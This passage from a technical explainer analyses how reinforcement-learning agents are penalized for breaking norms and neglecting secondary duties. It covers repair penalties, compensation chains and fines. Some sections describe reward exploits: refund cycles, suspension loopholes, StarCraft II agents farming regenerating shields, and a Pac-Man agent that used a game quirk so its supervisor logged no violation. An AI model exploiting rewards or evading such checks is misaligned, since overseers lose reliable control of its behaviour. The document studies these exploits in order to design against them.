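| PPO, all three norms | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 0.3% |
| DQN, no norms | 3.71 | 3.43 | 92% |
| DQN, all three norms | 0.86 | 0 | 0% |

Part of the improvement comes from eating fewer ghosts, because the agent has to stop only after eating one. If the trained PPO agent had ignored this duty at the baseline's rate per ghost eaten, it would still have failed to stop about 1.02 times per game. It actually failed 0.0032 times per game, which shows that it learned the secondary duty itself.

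However, the agent loses little by fulfilling this duty. A lost turn takes away 1 point, and the researchers searched only among penalties of 50 or more. The merchant is a harder test in this respect because it has to give up the goods it was about to sell.

With the extra duty, the agents won more games and broke the early-ghost duty less often, but they broke the ghost ban more often. DQN won 77 per cent of its games under all three norms, up from 18 per cent under the two conflicting norms. It missed the early-ghost duty in 12 per cent of games instead of 41 per cent, and ate 0.86 ghosts per game instead of 0.09. PPO's results changed in the same directions, but by less. The researchers searched for new penalties for each set of norms, so the penalties may have caused these changes, rather than the extra duty.

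These agents received a list of features, such as the ghosts' positions. When agents received screen images instead, training did not produce good policies for this set of norms. The researchers attribute such failures to the conflict between the ghost ban and the early-ghost duty, whose penalty comes long after the agent passes up a ghost.

### Verifying secondary duties after training

A designer can also check whether an agent fulfils its secondary duties instead of training it to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express such duties in a form equivalent to

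(O(A) ∧ ¬A) → O(○B)

In their example, a robot ought to keep a medicine cabinet full. If the cabinet is not full, the robot ought to ensure that someone places an order at the next step.

Here O(A) means that every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees A. To check an obligation, the program finds an optimal policy, removes the actions that policy doesn't choose from a model of the environment, and tests whether the required formula holds in the reduced model. Checking simpler obligations took 21 to 25 seconds on a cart-and-pole model with 50,000 states.

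This approach requires a model of the environment, but restraining bolts do not. It also shows only whether the formula is true or false, and doesn't give a number that a learner could use. Because the reward determines the obligations, the check can succeed for the wrong reason. If the reward gives the robot no reason to keep the cabinet full, O(A) is false, so the whole formula is true even if the robot never orders anything.

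If an agent fails a check, the designer can change its policy directly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this for a drone that must avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75 per cent. Their algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that probability when it is too low, and otherwise to raise the expected reward. The drone's expected reward fell from 142 to almost 120.

### Which measures register a repair

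Suppose the corridor robot must sound a warning during every second that it speeds. It drives at 1.5 m/s for one second and otherwise keeps to the limit. The table compares a robot that sounds the warning with one that stays silent. The weighted row uses invented penalties of 10 points for speeding and 4 for silence.

| Measure | Warning | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps | 1 | 1 |
| Norms broken, added over all steps | 1 | 2 |
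| Onsets, counted for each norm | 1 | 2 |
| Duration of speeding | 1 s | 1 s |
| Durations added across norms | 1 s | 2 s |
| Summed excess speed | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Weighted penalties | 10 | 14 |
| Robustness of both norms in one formula | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Counts, durations and weights all reflect the warning if the designer scores the secondary duty separately and adds the scores together. A weight that depends only on speed does not reflect the warning, however steeply the weight rises with speed.

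Robustness fails for a deeper reason. The two norms form the formula

□(v ≤ 1) ∧ □(v ≤ 1 ∨ warning)

Let ρ be the margin for the speed limit at some moment, and m the margin for the warning, which is negative if the robot is silent. "Or" takes the higher margin and "and" takes the lower, so the robustness at that moment is

min(ρ, max(ρ, m)) = ρ

The warning margin never affects the result, because max(ρ, m) is never lower than ρ. The same holds for the whole trace, and would still hold if the warning were due later. This corresponds numerically to full compliance, under which the secondary duty makes no difference.

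Scoring the two formulas separately helps only partly. A silent robot that drives 0.1 m/s over the limit scores no lower than −0.1 on the second formula, because it would have complied by driving slightly slower. The penalty for silence therefore cannot exceed the excess speed. A designer who wants silence to matter more can treat speeding as a yes-or-no trigger and attach a fixed penalty to the missing warning. The designer can also replace the minimum with an average, such as Mehdipour and colleagues', which gives the silent robot a lower score even when both norms are in one formula.

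### Secondary duties with a deadline

Some secondary duties allow time for the repair. Suppose a robot that speeds must report this before it returns to its dock. Let v again mean that people are present and the robot is not slow. The secondary duty is an achievement obligation, with the violation specification

◇(v ∧ (¬report U dock))

If the robot speeds at step 4 and docks at step 20 without reporting, it breaks the primary duty at step 4 and the secondary duty at step 20. Even a flat penalty distinguishes it from a robot that reports, because the two violations occur at different steps. The flat penalty fails to distinguish them if the robot is also breaking another norm when it docks.

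A robot that speeds several times avoids violating the secondary duty if it reports once after the last episode and before docking. A robot that speeds three times and never reports incurs only one penalty for failing to report. This is reasonable if one report can cover every incident. If each incident needs its own report, the automaton has to count the incidents not yet reported.

The specification is more complicated when the primary duty has a deadline too. Suppose a robot that has not delivered its parcel when the bell rings must notify the recipient before the building closes. If the bell rings only once, the specification is

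◇(order ∧ (¬delivered U (bell ∧ (¬notice U closing))))

A designer can avoid the nesting by having the parcel automaton set a label, "missed", when it enters its final state. The specification then becomes ◇(missed ∧ (¬notice U closing)). The software must set this label before the automaton resets, because the reset erases the record of the missed delivery.

Discounting can also make a slow repair unattractive. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and costs 1 point per step, and the penalty for neglecting it would come at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the robot carries out the repair only if

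1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ < 0.9¹⁰ · r₂

so r₂ must be above 18.7, although the repair costs only 10 points without discounting. If the robot could do the repair in a single step at a cost of 10 points, just before the deadline, a penalty above 11.1 would be enough. It would also have a reason to wait until that last step, because discounting makes a later cost count for less. In an unpredictable environment, a robot that waits that long may miss the deadline.

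## Charging twice for a broken duty and its neglected repair

A driver hits a parked car and drives off without leaving a name. If each duty has its own penalty, the driver loses r₁ for the collision and r₂ for not leaving a name. Some people would call this double penalization, or penalizing an agent under two norms for what is arguably one wrong. The duty to leave a name exists only because of the collision, so r₂ can look like an extra penalty for the collision.

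The case for two penalties is that the driver makes two choices. After the collision, the driver can still leave a name or drive away, and the owner of the parked car is better off with the name. If the driver loses r₁ either way, the driver has no reward-based reason to stop. The merchant was in the same position under the flat penalty and fought the bandits.

### One wrong or two

The objection is correct for some pairs of norms. One way to identify them is to take the first violation as given and check whether the agent could still have avoided the second.

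When norms overlap, as the separate speed rules for staff and visitors do, the agent breaks both with a single choice, so one penalty is enough.

The driver could have avoided the second violation, so leaving the scene is a further wrong. The two violations can also happen at the same time. In Forrester's puzzle, a brutal murder breaks both duties in one act, but the second violation is still avoidable because the murderer could have killed gently.

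Some secondary duties also compensate for the first wrong. If a customer pays an invoice late but with interest, the interest makes up for the delay and the seller has no complaint left. The owner of the parked car, however, still has a dent after the driver leaves a name. Once an agent has compensated in full, there is a case for dropping even the first penalty.

### What the second penalty deters

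In the model from the previous section, an agent gains g by breaking the primary duty, and then repairs the damage, at a cost of c, only if r₂ is greater than c. A violation therefore costs it r₁ plus the smaller of c and r₂, so it complies from the start if

r₁ + min(c, r₂) > g

Suppose that g = 8 and c = 2. Complying is worth 0.

| r₁ | r₂ | Violate and repair | Violate and neglect | Best choice if repair is possible | Best choice if it is not |
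|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Violate and repair | Either |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | −27 | Violate and repair | Comply |
| 7 | 3 | −1 | −2 | Comply | Comply |

Once r₂ is above c, an agent that can repair the damage does so and never incurs the r₂ penalty. Raising r₂ from 3 to 30 therefore affects only an agent that cannot make the repair. The increase deters that agent if it knows this in advance, but if it finds out afterwards, it loses 30 points instead of 3.

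An agent may also be unsure whether it will be able to make the repair. If the chance is 90 per cent and r₁ = 5, the violation is worth 8 − 5 − 0.9 × 2 − 0.1r₂ on average, so the agent complies once r₂ is above 12. A high r₂ can therefore deter, but only because the agent might be unable to make the repair. Raising r₁ to just above 6 would deter the same agent even if it were certain it could make the repair.

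Whether an agent that cannot make the repair deserves the second penalty depends partly on how it got into that position. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a parent whom there is no reason to punish for speeding to get a dying child to hospital. If an agent's own actions have left it unable to obey every norm, the paper suggests that it might deserve a penalty whatever it does next. By this standard, a robot that could not send a report because it ran down its battery by speeding has a weaker excuse than the merchant whose only road leads through bandit country. The paper leaves open how to tell such cases apart, which would require a learner's reward to depend on a record of its earlier choices.

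In their 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues set the merchant's penalties by trial and error, at 5 for entering danger and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The merchant can always hand them over, so in this model any second penalty above the value of the goods would lead to the same behaviour. They later computed a value of 67.7 for a version of the same game, which is consistent with this.

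### Adding, replacing and refunding

To avoid penalizing the agent twice, a designer could replace the first penalty with a single larger one if the agent neglects the repair. Alternatively, the designer could impose the larger penalty at once and cancel part of it when the agent makes the repair.

| Method | Total penalty with repair | Total penalty without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to a first penalty of 7 | 7 | 10 |
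| Replace a penalty of 7 with one of 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Charge 10 and refund 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |

If there is no discounting and every run lasts until the repair deadline, these methods have the same effect on a learner's behaviour. Someone who accepts a single penalty of 10 for an "aggravated" violation therefore has no reason to object to separate penalties of 7 and 3 because of their effect on behaviour. For a single pair of duties, the dispute about double penalization is only about how large the total should be.

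Adding and replacing differ when several primary duties share a secondary duty. Suppose a robot gets a penalty of 5 for speeding and 4 for blocking a doorway. One report covers both incidents, and failing to file it adds 3.

| Duties broken | Report filed | No report, adding | No report, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Blocking the doorway | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 9 | 12 | 15 |

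Replacement raises each primary penalty by 3, so it penalizes the robot twice for one missing report, even though it seemed to avoid double penalization. It also changes what the robot does if filing a report loses it 4 points. The robot never files one when the designer adds the penalties, whereas with replacement it files one, but only after breaking both duties. The higher total is reasonable if the missing report wrongs two people, such as a pedestrian in the corridor and a resident behind the door. Otherwise the designer should add 3 only once.

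Refunding differs from the other two methods in its timing, because the agent loses the full amount before it decides whether to make the repair. An agent that can end its run before the repair is due therefore can't avoid the repair penalty by stopping early. With g = 8, such an agent gains 8 − 7 = 1 point by violating and stopping if the designer adds the penalties. Under refunding it gets 8 − 10 = −2, so it complies. Discounting makes refunding more severe, since with γ = 0.9 a refund of 3 that arrives ten steps later is worth only about 1.05 at the time of the violation.

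Refunds can also be too generous. Suppose the designer keeps r₁ = 7 and r₂ = 3, and adds a refund of f for each repair. One round of violating and repairing is then worth

g + f − r₁ − c

With g = 8 and c = 2, the agent complies only while the refund f is below 1. If f exceeds r₁ + c (9 here), the agent gains overall even when the violation itself earns it nothing. With a refund of 10, a robot that gained nothing from speeding could still speed and report itself repeatedly, earning 1 point per round until the run ends. The StarCraft II agents that exploited regenerating shields had found a similar cycle.

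To prevent the cycle, the designer can keep the refund no larger than the original penalty, so that the robot loses at least as much reward in each round as the repair alone takes away. The software must also match each refund to a separate penalty the robot has already incurred. Otherwise the robot could file ten reports about one violation and collect ten refunds.

A full refund stops the cycle but removes most of the deterrence. Like the merchant's permission to take wood, it exactly cancels a penalty, so an agent that breaks the duty and then repairs it gets back all of r₁ and loses only c. An agent with g = 8 and c = 2 would break the duty every time.

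### Compensation chains

Some legal theorists regard the primary duty and its repair as a single norm. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) build a logic on this idea in *Logic of Violations*. They write A ⊗ B for a norm under which A is obligatory and B repairs a failure to do A. The symbol works like an ordered "or", since either A or B leads to an acceptable situation but A is preferable. To the person bound by it, the norm amounts to "do x or you will be sanctioned".

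In this logic, a situation is ideal if it satisfies A, sub-ideal if it fails A but satisfies B, and non-ideal if it fails both. The result depends on whether the two duties form one norm or two.

| Situation | One norm, A ⊗ B | Two separate norms |
|---|---|---|
| A done | Ideal | Ideal |
| A not done, B done | Sub-ideal | Non-ideal |
| Neither done | Non-ideal | Non-ideal |

The middle row differs because the duty to do A, taken alone, has no repair attached, so an agent that fails to do A has broken a norm outright, even if it does B. Governatori and Rotolo reject that conclusion. Their logic combines the two duties into a chain before compliance is assessed. An agent that neglects both duties has therefore failed one norm that it had two chances to satisfy, and there is no second violation to penalize.

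Chains can be longer. In 2019 the same researchers added deadlines to the logic, and Governatori and Rotolo's *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal Compliance* gives the example of a customer who has seven days to pay an invoice. If the customer misses that deadline, they must pay 5 per cent interest, and if they fail to do that, they must pay 10 per cent. Suppose the invoice is for €1,000 and the customer eventually pays €1,100. Counting broken duties gives a total of two, but Governatori and Rotolo consider the customer legally compliant because the law here is meant to protect the seller's rights.

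The grades don't give a learner enough information because they contain no amounts. A customer who pays 5 per cent interest gets the same grade as one who pays 10 per cent. In 2006 the researchers left finer degrees of violation to future work. A designer could base penalties on the agent's position in the chain, such as 1 for relying on the first repair and 2 for relying on the second, but would still have to decide how much task reward each position is worth.

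The chain also treats too many duties as compensation. Under the 2006 rules, any duty that arises when another is broken can become a repair for it. In Forrester's example, a killer who murders gently would then count as having repaired the murder. The 2019 paper describes reparative obligations more carefully, as a subclass of contrary-to-duty obligations. A designer should form a chain only when the secondary duty makes up for the violation, as interest does for a late payment.

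Even genuine repairs can deter too little. Governatori and Rotolo imagine that John eats a cake meant for his mother's guests, and that she tells him to buy another or apologize. Suppose eating the cake is worth 8 points, r₁ is 5, buying a new cake takes away 4 points, and apologizing takes away 1. If John has to buy a new cake, he loses 9 points for the violation, so he leaves the cake alone. If he can apologize instead, he loses only 6, so a reward-maximizing John eats the cake and apologizes. If an agent can choose among repairs, the one with the smallest penalty determines the deterrent, but if it has to make all of them, their penalties add up.

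In the extreme case, the repair requires nothing of the agent because it is always already done. The 2006 logic counts such a norm as satisfied whatever the agent does. The 2019 logic does not, because it was designed to keep track of violations. A designer who keeps r₁ after a repair makes the same choice.

### When the repair prolongs the violation

So far the first penalty has been a single charge. If it grows with time, an agent may increase it by fulfilling the secondary duty.

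In an invented example, a driver has had a collision and the car is blocking the road. The driver loses 1 point for each step the car stays there. The secondary duty is to wait at the scene for the police, who arrive after ten steps, and a driver who leaves early loses 5 points. A reward-maximizing driver therefore leaves at once, losing 5 points instead of 10. Restraining bolts would have this effect because they penalize a violated maintenance obligation again at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the driver would still lose about 6.5 points by waiting.

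The simplest remedy is to make r₂ larger than the total penalty for the longest possible wait. Without discounting, an r₂ of 11 is enough for a wait of ten steps but not for one of thirty. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty for waiting never exceeds 10, so an r₂ of 10 is enough for a wait of any length. The driver then stays at the scene but is still penalized for staying. The designer could instead change how the first penalty accumulates.

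| Penalty for blocking the road | Wait ten steps | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step until the car moves | 10 | 5 |
| Suspended while the driver waits | 0 | 5 |
| 3 once, however long it lasts | 3 | 8 |
| 1 per step until the police arrive, even if the driver has gone | 10 | 15 |

All three alternatives make waiting the better choice, and an agent can exploit each of them.

Suspending the penalty while a secondary duty is in force can give an agent a reason to trigger that duty deliberately. Suppose a van driver would gain 0.8 points per step by stopping in the road to unload. Normally the penalty of 1 per step prevents this. If deliberately scraping a bollard incurs a penalty of 4 points but suspends the stopping penalty for ten steps, the driver gains 8 points and loses 4. The driver also has no reason to call the police, since the suspension lasts until they come. The designer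 could begin the suspension only once the driver has called the police, limit its length, and set the collision penalty above 8.

A designer can easily build suspension the way Neufeld and colleagues build permissions, by returning 1 point for every step at which the driver is both blocking the road and waiting. The amount returned must match the penalty exactly. If the designer returned 1.1 points, the driver would gain 0.1 per step by waiting and would have a reason to prolong the wait.

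A single penalty has the same weakness as any onset count. Once the police have left, the driver loses nothing more by leaving the car in the road. The designer can correct this by starting a new penalty when the wait ends.

If the penalty continues after the driver leaves, it no longer affects the decision to stay, which then depends only on r₂. But a driver who has to take an injured passenger to hospital then loses 15 points. And if leaving the scene ends the run, the later penalties are never applied, so the driver again loses only 5 points for leaving.

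Where possible, it is better to change the secondary duty so that fulfilling it doesn't require a further violation. If the driver may pull over and wait at the roadside, the road is clear after a step or two, and the designer can leave both penalties as they were.

These exploits are hypothetical, but *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes a trained agent that found a similar gap. During training, a supervisor program removed any action that broke the norm against eating ghosts. Pac-Man learned to enter the power pellet's square at the same moment as a ghost. Because of a quirk in the game, the ghost became edible and Pac-Man ate it in the same step, and the supervisor recorded no violation. Neufeld then added a rule against entering that square. With the supervisor also active during testing, the retrained agent ate no ghosts and won 81 per cent of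 its games.

### Fines as prices

People can also come to see a penalty as the price of breaking a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A fine is a price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay on when parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness, and the other four did not, for comparison. The number of late parents rose significantly under the fine and did not fall after the centres removed it.

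Gneezy and Rustichini argue that a contract leaves much unstated, and that a penalty can change what people know about it. Before the fine, a parent might have felt guilty towards the teacher or been unsure how the centre would react. After it, a parent could see lateness as a service with a known price. In chain notation, such a parent reads "be on time" as "be on time ⊗ pay" and considers the matter settled after paying.

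It isn't clear how general this effect is. The study covered few centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, note that it recorded only a weekly average for each. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price*, used online surveys to test the idea for day care and for taxes, and fines reduced non-compliance in both cases. But survey answers may differ from what parents actually do, so this doesn't refute the original result.

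Whatever the truth about parents, the effect cannot occur in the same way in a learner that maximizes its return. Such a learner has no guilt for the fine to displace, and every penalty is a price to it from the start. Let V be a policy's expected return from everything except the penalty in question, and N its expected discounted count of violations. Suppose the designer raises the penalty from r to r′, and the best policy changes from π to π′. Each policy is the best under its own penalty, so

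V(π) − rN(π) ≥ V(π′) − rN(π′)

V(π′) − r′N(π′) ≥ V(π) − r′N(π)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling V gives

(r′ − r)(N(π) − N(π′)) ≥ 0

Since r′ is greater than r, N(π′) cannot be greater than N(π). Setting r = 0 covers the case where no fine existed before, so introducing a fine for breaking a norm can never increase violations of that norm by a learner that finds the best policy. It can increase violations of other norms, as when a high penalty for eating ghosts made Pac-Man fail its duty to eat one early. The result may also not hold for an agent that is still learning.

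A designer can still produce a result that resembles the day-care one by replacing a ban with a penalty. Suppose a supervisor program blocks every action that would make a robot speed. If the designer removes the program and instead deducts 5 points for speeding, a robot that gains 8 points by speeding will start speeding. Violations rise because the ban is gone, and they would rise further without the penalty.
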